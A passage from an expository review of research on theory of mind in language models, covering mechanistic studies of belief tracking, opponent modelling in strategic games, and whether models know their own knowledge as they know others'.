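Probes can show that a network contains a character's belief, but not how it works the belief out. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole computation, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They needed stories simpler than Noor's, so that they could change one element at a time. In their example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the network arrives at "coffee" as follows:

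1. It marks the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a mark for "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get one for "second". These ordering IDs are patterns in the activations at each word (layers 20 to 34).

2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", whose activations now hold "second character, second object, second drink" (layers 33 to 38). The activations at "beer" hold the same for "first".

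3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network copies their marks to the last token of the prompt, where the answer will start. An attention head finds the earlier word with matching marks and retrieves its drink mark, "second drink". The researchers call this the binding lookback.

4. The last token now holds "second drink", but not yet the word itself (layers 34 to 52). In another lookback, between layers 52 and 56, the network finds the drink with this mark and retrieves "coffee".

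It resembles finding a library book by its shelf number. The catalogue entry gives the book's location but doesn't contain its text.

To test the account, Prakash and colleagues ran the network on a second story, in which Carla and the cup come first and the drink in the cup is tea. They copied the activations at the last token from this run into the run on the original story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, since by then the network had retrieved the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The account predicts this answer because the copied activations represented "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

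Another lookback handles what the characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know about the coffee. Otherwise, the right answer about him is "unknown". The network forms a mark for this relation at the added sentence and uses it at later words to retrieve information about Carla. The researchers again copied activations, this time from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Copying them at the added sentence changed the answer up to layer 23, and copying them at the question changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they copied both, as one would expect if the two places hold matching halves of a link that the network completes between layers 24 and 31.

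In the drinks stories, each character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, so no one holds a false belief. The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only from what they do or observe. These experiments therefore mainly show how the network tracks which characters know what, although Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM stories.

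Steele and colleagues studied direct conflicts between belief and reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that language models store the colour in one part of the activations and use another part, at the end of the question, to select between Anna's belief and reality. Changing the stored colour affected answers about reality nearly as much as answers about Anna's belief. Changing the selector always switched the answer between the true colour and the believed one. Removing the belief selector from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero.

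In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones. But changing the colour stored at those words had much the same effect on answers about beliefs as on answers about reality, so a researcher who relied on the probe would have looked for the selector in the wrong place.

### Does passing the test show belief tracking?

The argument that it does has three premises:

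- The system answers false-belief questions correctly.
- It doesn't get these answers from memorised stories.
- It doesn't get them from surface cues in the wording.

If all three are true, the natural explanation is that the system holds information about the character's belief separately from the facts and uses that information to answer.

Language models now normally answer questions about short stories correctly, but GPT-4o scored 9% on the adversarial stories, so success on short stories doesn't guarantee success on complicated ones. A conclusion that a system tracks what others believe can therefore cover only the kinds of stories on which it succeeds.

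Memorisation is a real possibility because texts about Sally and Anne are common in training data. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write the 40 tasks from scratch. This rules out memorised answers to those exact questions, but the models could still have reused a memorised plot with new names, which would explain GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark.

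Sahin and colleagues found stronger evidence against memorisation in the newer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They identified attention heads that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Largely the same heads responded when a photograph no longer matched the scene it showed, and when a variable in a Python program kept an old value. In Python, `b = a` makes `b` another name for the same list, while `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy that stays the same when `a` changes. The copy is then out of date in the same way as Noor's belief about the milk. Because a program like this has no plot to remember, the heads' response to it is harder to explain as memorisation of familiar stories.

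Surface cues are a problem mostly in smaller systems. In the stories about Carol, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol had seen came first or last, so it was partly relying on sentence order. Another 3-billion-weight system was tested on what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the story mentioned a single colour, which it could copy, and 28% when there were two. The 7-billion-weight systems passed regardless of order. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol sees, the answer changed accordingly in 99% of cases.

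The conclusion that language models track what characters believe is well supported for a few open models and short stories. Researchers can read a character's belief from the model's activations, change it there and get the answer they predicted, and find parts of the same mechanism in other material. Outside researchers can't repeat these interventions on GPT-4o because its weights aren't public.

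A system can track beliefs using a mechanism that it also uses for photographs and Python lists. If a general mechanism for outdated information yields "oat milk" for Noor and the system answers from it, the system has information about her belief and uses it. People seem to have something more specialised, since one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. In Qwen, by contrast, pushing the heads in the direction found with photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than pushing them in the direction found with beliefs.

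The objection is stronger against the larger claim that such a system has theory of mind, which also requires connecting beliefs with actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that GPT-4o came close to human judgments in a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do were also often inconsistent with the beliefs it inferred from their actions. This connection is almost untested with real people. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, checked 25 works on language models and found no experiment that assigns a move, such as a concession in a negotiation, and compares the system's forecast of a person's response with the actual response.

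A system may also infer a belief correctly but not act on it. In *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark in which users bring mistaken beliefs to practical tasks, language models generally produced better solutions when the prompt asked them to consider the user's mental state. A coding agent might therefore answer correctly, if asked, that the shop's owner expects dollars, but still hand over the code without mentioning cents.

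## Modelling opponents, partners and copies of itself

In games, researchers can easily see whether a system acts on what it has inferred about another player, because the rules determine the best move against a given opponent and the score shows whether the system played it. They can also tell the system that it is facing a person, another AI or a copy of itself, and see whether it plays differently.

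### What counts as an opponent model

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models and simple programs played this game repeatedly. The language models wrote a short rationale before each move, nearly 32,000 in all.

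A Gemini model and a Claude model then read about 3,200 of the rationales and marked whether each one modelled the opponent. They disagreed on 424. Gemini counted a rationale only if it contained a clear hypothesis about the opponent, for example that it seemed to be playing tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), while Claude counted any reasoning that depended on past moves, such as "since they have cooperated, I will...".

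Under the general definition of a partner model, a system models its opponent when it has information about how that opponent chooses moves, good enough to predict some of them, and uses this information to choose its own. This definition is better than Claude's or Gemini's standard. Claude's is too loose because tit for tat would pass, although it only copies a move and has no information about how its opponent chooses. Gemini's can miss a system that has a good model but doesn't write it down, and can accept one that writes down a hypothesis and ignores it.

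A system can correctly predict an opponent's move without needing the prediction to choose its own. Gemini was playing a program that alternated between cooperating and defecting. In its rationale, it described the pattern, correctly predicted that the program would defect next, and chose to defect too. But it also noted that defecting would earn more in that round whatever the opponent did, so it would have had the same reason to defect without the prediction.

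Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales do guide the moves. OpenAI's model retaliated against 76% of defections when its rationale modelled the opponent, and never when it didn't. However, a rationale for retaliating will almost always mention the defection, which is enough to count as modelling on the looser standard. Modelling and retaliation would therefore occur together even if the rationale had no influence on the move.

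### Predicting a move without acting on it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others will do "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them "functional theory of mind". To separate the two, they had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. If that move is rock, any sensible player should keep playing paper after a few rounds.

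They measured play by its regret per round, which is how much less the system earned than the best possible player:

*regret* = (1/*T*) Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r*ₜ is the system's reward in round *t* and *r*\*ₜ is the best player's. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Someone who plays at random against an opponent who always plays rock earns 0 on average, while the best player earns 1, so random play has a regret of 1. The researchers asked for predictions in separate prompts, and calculated what the regret would have been if the system had played the best response to each prediction.

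| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. Even when Riemer and colleagues told the newer Llama-3-70B what the opponent was about to play, its regret was still 0.24, three times that of the learning program, which was told nothing in advance.

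The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, shows the opposite pattern. It can play well while predicting badly because repeating whatever won last time is enough against an opponent that never changes. Low regret therefore shows that a system has adapted, but not that it has a model of its opponent. Against opponents that reacted to its moves, the DeepSeek model's regret in this game rose to 0.91.

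Newer systems show a similar gap when they have to cooperate. *EnactToM* (2026) tests agents on joint tasks in a simulated environment and also asks them what their partners believe. On the hard tasks, seven frontier systems answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly, but none could complete any task reliably. Gemini-Pro had the highest score on the questions, at 63%, and completed 7% of the tasks in single attempts.

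A failed joint task is harder to interpret than a lost round of rock-paper-scissors, because the agents also have to plan and carry out many steps. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark based on failures in teams of AI agents, attributes some of these failures to communication protocols, tools or design. It also cites earlier tests in which systems scored above 80% on understanding a shared task but below 40% on questions about their partner's knowledge. A system that fails such questions may have no correct belief about its partner to act on.

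### Winning without a good model

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people who had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. The models played the same programs under similar conditions. Against programs with fixed patterns, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, apparently because they found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, got worse as the games went on. Neither the people nor the models learned to exploit the most complex pattern.

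To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Here the score depended on how well the program predicted a player's moves and how simple it was. The simplest program that predicted people well counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also kept track of the previous move, using a 3 × 3 table, and the one for GPT-5.1 used a 3 × 3 × 3 table.

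The difference matters against an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Each move makes up a third of the total, so the simple count doesn't help predict the next one. The larger table does, because it shows that paper always follows rock. But a program can predict a player's choices without working the way the player does, and Wang and colleagues treat their programs as hypotheses. The program for people also describes an average, so expert players may well keep track of more.

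Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, could check more directly because they knew the opponents' exact beliefs. In their version of hide-and-seek, both players choose one of two options in each round. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. The opponents were programs, and the more advanced ones modelled the other player in turn. The researchers could read from each program both the probability it gave to the system choosing option 1 (its belief) and the probability that the program would choose option 1 itself.

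They could therefore separately measure the system's score, its forecast of the opponent's choice, and its report of the opponent's belief. A good score doesn't require a good forecast. If the opponent will choose option 1 with 90% probability, a seeker that forecasts 55% makes the same choice as one that forecasts 90%.

Training on good moves improved the play of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. As a seeker against one of the advanced programs, it went from losing 13.5 points per 50-round match to winning 2.3. Another version, trained to write out a strategy and a prediction before its move, also played better. But its forecasts were less accurate than answering "50%" every time would have been: their mean squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for the constant answer.

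The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 on recorded matches. Its reports of the opponent's belief had an error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering "50%". In a separate test of 54 decisions, it chose the best move 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own report of the belief, and 96.3% when the researchers told it the opponent's actual belief. GPT-5.4 could use the opponent's belief to choose a move but often failed to infer that belief from the opponent's moves.

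This looks like the reverse of Llama-2's problem, but the opponents were very different. An opponent that always plays rock is trivial to predict, whereas these programs changed as the match went on. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches, and a simple rule could have turned the supplied belief into the right move. Xie and colleagues note that their single two-option game often can't distinguish a player who tracks beliefs from one who reacts to recent results.

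### Opponent models in written notes

In a long game, the system also has to keep what it has learned. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play poker against each other for 100 hands per session. In half of the 20 sessions, players could keep a file of notes from one hand to the next. Players received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

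Players with a notes file began by labelling their opponents ("aggressive player") and usually moved on to predictions, for example that a player who bets and then checks is probably weak. One player noted that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" and later made Doyle fold by raising three times with a poor hand. Bluffs based on such a model occurred in 18% of hands with strategy advice and 12% without. In the ten sessions without a notes file, the coders found no opponent models or bluffs of this kind.

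The result is so clean partly because of how the study measured opponent models. The coders were language models, and the check on their reliability used samples of the notes, which half the players didn't have. Players without a notes file had much less opportunity to show that they were modelling an opponent. The instructions also allowed one group to write notes and forbade the other. Lin and Hou suggest adding a group that is asked to reflect on its opponents but can't save the result, which would show whether the memory or the reflection matters.

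The players' decisions offer some independent evidence that those with notes adapted to particular opponents. They followed a standard textbook strategy in 67 to 68% of their opening decisions, compared with 78 to 79% for players without notes. Their play against an opponent also changed more after they first labelled that opponent than other players' play did around an arbitrary hand, but one test of this change was not statistically significant.

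Of 56 labels in the notes, 55% got the direction of the opponent's behaviour right, which is indistinguishable from guessing, but more emphatic labels tended to describe opponents who played more unusually. The players may have had little to discover about each other, since all three were the same system.

### Guessing against people and AIs

Some opponents are modelling the system in turn, and then it matters how far it expects them to reason. The standard example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Suppose that people who don't think about it guess 50 on average. Someone who expects this should guess two-thirds of 50, or about 33. Someone who expects everyone to reason that far should guess two-thirds of 33, or about 22. After *k* steps, the guess is

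50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which gives 14.8 for *k* = 3 and approaches 0 as *k* grows. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone chooses it, nobody can do better by changing their own guess. But it is a poor choice against ordinary people, most of whom stop after one or two steps. A good player therefore needs a view of who the opponents are.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, described this game to 28 systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt said the opponents were humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each system answered each version 50 times, making 4,200 trials in all. Seven systems showed either no clear difference between versions or an odd one (GPT-3.5's median guess was 50 in all three). Among the other 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves.

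Kim concludes that these 21 systems are self-aware and consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than people. The difference they draw between humans and AIs is large and appears in all 21. However, a system could draw it without any information about itself, simply by believing that people reason a step or two and that AIs play the equilibrium. It could have learned this from texts about game theory and computers.

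Only the comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is relevant to whether a model has a self-model, and the median difference between those two conditions was zero. Kim's criteria for self-awareness did not require a difference. OpenAI's o1, for example, counted as self-aware even though it guessed 0 in every trial against AIs, whether or not the prompt described them as similar to it.

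Some of the other systems showed a small effect. Nine of the 21 lowered their median guess by 0.25 to 5 points when the AIs were "like you", while the other twelve had a median of 0 in both AI conditions. The mean was lower in the "like you" condition for 20 of the 21. These systems evidently responded to the phrase, but they may have taken it to mean only that the opponents were strong or all alike. To rule this out, Kim would have needed another description of strong opponents, such as "AI models like" some other named system.

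A system with a good model of itself may have no reason to guess lower. If it expects exact copies to choose the same number as it does, everyone ties, and 0 is no better than 40. Systems that already guess 0 can't go any lower, so the game can't show whether they distinguish their copies from other AIs. Kim acknowledges this limit and notes that the results may also depend on the wording of the prompt.

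The systems' general beliefs about AIs were not very accurate either. If the 28 systems had played each other using their median guesses against "other AI models", the average guess would have been about 7.8 and the target about 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which guessed 5, would have beaten all the systems that guessed 0.

### Cooperating with a supposed copy

In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), systems played a public goods game, in which the players can contribute to a common pool. Two players each receive 10 points per round for 20 rounds and decide how many to contribute. The pool grows by 60% and they share it equally, so a player who contributes *C* out of a total of *T* earns

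(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2

Each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player and 0.8 to the other. A selfish player therefore does best by contributing nothing, unless it expects the other player to make the same choice, as a copy with the same instructions might well do. If both contribute everything, each earns 16 points per round, compared with 10 if both keep everything.

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In some games they told each system that it was playing "another AI agent", and in others they falsely told it that it was playing a system with its own name. The opponent was always the other member of the pair. They also told the systems to favour the common good, told them to favour their own payoff, or gave neither instruction, and ran 100 games for each combination. In a second experiment, they reworded the prompts,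 stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and stopped asking for reasoning.

The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt gave the system's own name instead of "another AI agent".

| System | Both favour the common good: original | Reworded | Both favour their own payoff: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
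| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

(One sentence in the paper reports that selfish pairs also contributed less in the original experiment, but its table and its conclusions show that they contributed more.)

With the original prompts, selfish players contributed more, as one would expect if the system predicts that its copy will match its choice. But players who favour the common good contributed less, which the same prediction gives them no reason to do. With the new wording, most of the changes shrank to about half a point or less, and several reversed. Some of the original effect may come from the constant reminders. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it had received its "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent.

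In a third experiment, the systems actually played copies of themselves, in groups of four. When instructed to favour the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if it was told about the copies, whereas it had contributed less in both earlier experiments. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any instruction. Overall, 7 of the 12 comparisons were significant.

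The name clearly matters in some conditions. In the original experiment, most systems differed by two or three points in the first round, before they had seen any of the opponent's moves. But the direction of the difference depends on the instructions, the wording and the system, so these results don't support a general rule that AIs cooperate more, or less, with their copies.

These results also do not show that the systems were reacting to themselves. Long and Teplica compared a system's own name only with "another AI agent", so any specific name might have had the same effect. They also told GPT-4o in the prompt that it would play against GPT-4o, but not that it was GPT-4o itself. Claude Sonnet 4 did not always identify the name as its own. It once wrote that an opponent called "Claude Sonnet 4" "suggests I'm playing against another AI", with different strategic considerations from a human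 player.

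## Whether a system knows itself in the way it knows others

The coding agent can also be wrong about its own knowledge. Suppose it read the refund code an hour ago, and the shop's owner has been working on the same file since. If the owner changed a line, the agent's information is out of date. To realise it should read the file again, the agent has to reason about itself as it would about Noor the barista, who did not see the swap and still believes the pitcher holds what it did before.

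Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people know their own minds through the same ability they use to understand other people or through a separate one. These accounts predict different failures of self-knowledge, and researchers can test some of the predictions on language models.

### Privileged access

A person has privileged access to a mental state if they can know about it in a way that nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you say and do.

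Testing whether a language model has privileged access to itself means comparing it with an observer that has the same behavioural evidence, such as another language model reading the same transcript. An agent that rereads its transcript to find out which files it edited has a self-model but not privileged access, since any other reader could find out the same.

A system's accurate report about itself may not depend on privileged access. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) found that a language model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. However, *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that Song and colleagues later found that the model usually answered "low" when the prompt had asked for a factual sentence. Another language model could infer the temperature just as well from the prompt and the sentence.

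*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the answer also depends on what the observer is allowed to do. One conversation may not reveal how much a language model values price over comfort when it picks a hotel, but an observer who can run the model a thousand times can estimate this from its choices.

Researchers test for privileged access by having language models predict their own behaviour, or by planting a concept in a model's activations and asking the model about it. Van Duijn and colleagues call the results mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for instance, language models trained on facts about themselves predicted their own behaviour no better than outsiders trained on the same facts.

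### Four accounts of how people know their own minds

In *How We Know Our Own Minds* (2009), the philosopher Peter Carruthers compared four accounts of how self-knowledge relates to "mindreading", another name for theory of mind. The accounts differ mainly over how people find out what they believe, want or intend.

| Account | How people know their own beliefs | What tests should find |
|---|---|---|
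| Two mechanisms | A monitor detects them, and a separate mindreading system handles other people | Some people lose self-knowledge and keep mindreading, and others the reverse |
| One mechanism, two routes | The mindreading system has direct access to them, but has to infer what others believe | Damage to the system impairs both abilities, while damage to one route impairs one |
| Self-knowledge first | They introspect, and understand others by imagining themselves in the same position | Nobody can understand others without knowing their own mind |
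| Mindreading first | They interpret themselves, much as they interpret others | The two abilities fail together, and misleading evidence makes people wrong about themselves |

Carruthers defended the last account. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The mindreading system receives what a person perceives. This includes their own behaviour, the words they say silently to themselves and the images they call to mind.
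2. It does not receive their beliefs, decisions and intentions directly.
3. To find out what the person believes or intends, it therefore has to interpret this evidence, as it does with anyone else.
4. The interpretation is fast and unconscious, so the result seems like direct knowledge.

On Carruthers's view, people still know more about themselves than about others, because nobody else can hear their silent speech. They can also introspect what they see or picture. He denied only that they can introspect attitudes like beliefs and intentions.

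His main evidence was that people often explain themselves wrongly without noticing. One experiment involved a split-brain patient, someone whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers showed the instruction "walk" to only the right half. The patient stood up and, when asked why, mentioned going to get a Coke. The left half, which controls speech, had not received the instruction, so it evidently made up a plausible intention from what the patient was doing.

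A defender of introspection can accept all this and say that people interpret themselves only when direct access fails. The experiment can't rule that out, but it does undermine one common argument for introspection, which is that our knowledge of our own intentions feels direct. The patient's false explanation apparently felt direct too.

### The case for a separate monitor

In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich had already argued for two mechanisms, against earlier versions of the view Carruthers defends. They distinguish detecting a mental state (she wants ice cream) from reasoning about it (so she will go to the shop). They accept that people use mindreading to detect other people's states and to reason about anyone's, including their own. But they propose that people detect their own states with a separate, very simple monitoring mechanism. It copies a belief such as "the shop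 closes at six", puts "I believe that" in front, and stores the result as a new belief.

This division allows for some of the errors Carruthers emphasises. In a study by Nisbett and Schachter, people tolerated stronger electric shocks after the researchers gave them a placebo pill and said it caused palpitations. Most of the participants denied that this description had made any difference. Nichols and Stich classify this as a mistake in reasoning about the causes of one's behaviour, and their monitor doesn't do that kind of reasoning.

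Their main objection to self-interpretation is that people often have too little behaviour to interpret. Someone sitting still can say accurately what they are thinking. In one experiment, participants had to decide whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. Afterwards they reported having run through part of the alphabet in their heads, and the more letters they reported, the longer they had taken to answer.

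This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that people rely only on their visible behaviour to know their own minds. It is weaker against Carruthers, because a string of letters in the head is silent speech, which his mindreading system can use. Nichols and Stich also consider a version in which the system has access to the beliefs themselves, and reply that it would then have nothing left to infer. But Carruthers's system has access only to the silent speech, so it must still infer the belief behind it.

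Children provide a more direct comparison. If people use one ability to understand themselves and others, children should learn to do both at about the same age. Gopnik and Astington tested this with a candy box that turned out to contain pencils. Children who wrongly said that another child would expect pencils also tended to say that they had expected pencils themselves. Nichols and Stich reply that the children got their own earlier belief wrong because their memory of it was too weak. They cite German and Leslie, who showed children a video of either themselves or another child looking for a biscuit in the wrong place. Children who watched themselves were much more likely to explain the search by a false belief.

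In another experiment, by Wimmer and colleagues, children either looked into a box or didn't. Three-year-olds were good at saying whether they knew what was in it, but significantly worse at saying whether another child knew. This seems to count against the view that mindreading comes first. But children may be able to answer the question about themselves without detecting a mental state, by trying to think of what is in the box and answering "no" when nothing comes to mind. The philosopher Robert Gordon calls a similar strategy for beliefs an "ascent routine": people answer "Do you believe it's raining?" by considering whether it is raining. Nichols and Stich correctly object that this can't work for questions about hopes or plans, but Wimmer's question was about knowledge.

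In *The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's "I"*, Nichols (2000) adds an argument from toddlers' mistakes. Fourteen-month-olds shared the crackers they liked themselves, even with an experimenter who had made a disgusted face at crackers and a happy one at broccoli. Nichols argues that they attributed their own preference to the experimenter, so they must have been able to detect it. The argument is weak because a child can reach for crackers because it likes them, without having any belief about what it likes. McCarthy's distinction between following a goal and observing it applies here too.

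Finally, Nichols and Stich look for people who have only one of the two abilities, knowing their own minds or reading other people's. Autistic children often failed false-belief tests at an age when others passed, yet two of three autistic adults in a study of inner experience could describe theirs in detail. One had been picturing a key in a lock to work out why it wouldn't turn. Conversely, some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their actions, but did quite well on theory-of-mind tests. Neither group settles the matter, and Carruthers did not accept that either condition separates the two abilities. The three autistic adults could pass simple theory-of-mind tests, so their mindreading was at least partly intact, and Carruthers allows that people can introspect mental pictures, such as the one of the key.

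### Learning about others by observing oneself

*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) describes a small software counterpart to the idea that self-knowledge comes first. A program searches for a target on an 11 × 11 grid and can see only the 5 × 5 area around it. Its planner stores a probability for each square where the target might be, and these probabilities serve as its belief. A neural network has to predict, from a few steps of an agent's path, which of several identical objects the agent is after. Other agents' beliefs aren't observable, so the researchers trained the network on the program's beliefs during its own searches.

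Learning to predict beliefs slightly improved the network's predictions of targets. The largest overall difference came after training on 25 maps, when the network was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a version that never learned about beliefs. The difference reached about seven points (58% and 51%, after 15 maps) when the agent could not yet see its target and had to rely on its belief. The network could also predict agents that planned less carefully or moved more slowly than the program, though less accurately.

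The engineers copied the program's beliefs out of the planner, so the program didn't have to learn how to access them. Recordings from another agent's planner would presumably have worked as well, because nothing in the training data depended on the beliefs being the program's own. The experiment shows that examples of one agent's beliefs can help to predict other agents, but it can't show whether a system that has learned to model others will also model itself.

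### The room and the containers

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested this with a text-based game. The system being tested is player A, who has a teammate, B, and two opponents, C and D. Each story describes players entering or leaving a room and moving objects between a bag, a box and a basket. Players in the room know about everything that happens there, while those outside learn only who enters or leaves.

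At the end of the story, the system learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the system chooses one of three actions:

- Ask another player what is in a container, which costs half a point.
- Tell another player what is in a container, which also costs half a point. The player may lie.
- Pass, which costs nothing.

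Ackerman tested 28 language models released since May 2024, some of them both with and without a reasoning trace. Each system got 26 kinds of story, with ten versions of each that used different objects and containers. Ten people, recruited through online groups on AI alignment, played each kind once. They did well on all the tasks, which Ackerman treats only as evidence that people can do them.

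In one story about the system's own knowledge, all four players are in the room and C puts an apple in the box. The system's player then leaves, and the system learns that it will have to say what is in the box.

The system has left the room, and when it last knew the box's contents, there was an apple inside. B, C and D are still in the room. Either opponent, C or D, could have moved the apple, and under the rules the system would not be told. Its teammate B has been in the room throughout and has no reason to lie to it, so Ackerman counts "ask B" as correct. If the system had stayed in the room, the correct action would be to pass.

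GPT-5 passed when it responded without a reasoning trace, but with one it noted that the others had stayed in the room and could have moved things, and it asked B.

The stories about a teammate's knowledge are similar, except that B has to answer and the system knows what is in the container. If someone switched the object while B was outside, the system should tell B. If B was there for the switch, the system should pass. Both tasks have two plausible actions, and a system that always chooses the same one scores 50%.

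Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 98% on the teammate's knowledge and 50% on their own. No system did notably better than chance on its own knowledge, and newer or more capable systems did no better than others. Scores on this task were unrelated to scores on any of the others. GPT-4o got 90% on the teammate's knowledge, so Ackerman's claim that systems older than GPT-5 failed every task without reasoning is too strong.

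With reasoning, the best systems were nearly perfect on all the tasks, including their own knowledge.

### Missing self-knowledge or a habit

A system could fail because of a habit in how it chooses actions. Without reasoning, systems often tell a player something that the player already knows. In one story, C puts an orange in the bag while everyone watches. B leaves, then C, and B will have to name what is in the bag. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. With a reasoning trace, it noticed that B had seen the orange, so it passed.

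This habit explains many errors about teammates and opponents, but not the failure on the system's own knowledge. Telling is wrong in every story where the system itself has to answer, so always telling would score zero. A system that always passes would get exactly 50%.

Always passing might also be a habit, for example a reluctance to ask. To test this, Ackerman ran two control experiments in which the systems responded without reasoning. In one, a list of what each player knows replaced the story. In the other, the story stayed the same, but the system answered a question such as "Does B know for certain?" instead of choosing an action. The table gives average scores for seven fairly capable systems, though the scores for the questions cover only six of them.

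| Task | Story and action | List and action | Story and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89% | 98% | 95% |

Given the list, six of the seven systems made the right choice about their own knowledge every time, so they can ask when they need to. The seventh, DeepSeek V3.1, fell from 60% to 43%. The systems also did much worse on questions about themselves than on questions about B, even though the questions required no action. They almost always correctly named what a mistaken teammate believed was in the container. Together, these results make it unlikely that the explanation is merely a habit of passing or telling.

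These results don't establish that the systems lack an ability specific to themselves. The list supplies the missing step, because for a player who has left, it includes the reminder that "Things can happen while you are out of the room." Some systems could also answer the question without acting on the answer. Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly 78% of the time but scored 50% in the game. Seven weaker systems averaged 74% on the question, better than the capable ones, but only 39% in the game.

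The game's scoring creates another problem. A player who asks a truthful teammate and then answers correctly gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. A player who passes and answers from memory gains *p* points on average, where *p* is the probability that the object is still there, so passing is better whenever *p* is above 0.5. Someone who knows the apple may be gone, but thinks there is a 70% chance that it is still there, should pass. Ackerman counts this as an error, and chose the point values arbitrarily. The questions avoid this problem because no points are deducted for them, so they are better evidence than the actions.

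The comparison with the teammate is also uneven, even for the questions. The story describes the switch that B missed, but when the system's own information may be out of date, the system has to consider events that the story doesn't mention. It might be equally bad at this for any player. A fairer test would have B and the system's player leave together while C stays, then ask the system about both players who left. If it says that B also knows for certain, its problem isn't specific to judging itself.

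Gordon's ascent routine may explain why the systems show the opposite pattern to Wimmer's three-year-olds. A child who hasn't looked into the box tries to think of an answer and has none, whereas a system that does the same in Ackerman's game comes up with "apple" and passes. If this explanation is right, the system should do better when its player has never seen anything go into the container, but none of the stories tests this. Ackerman cites research in which an ability more like the one in the game appeared only in children over five.

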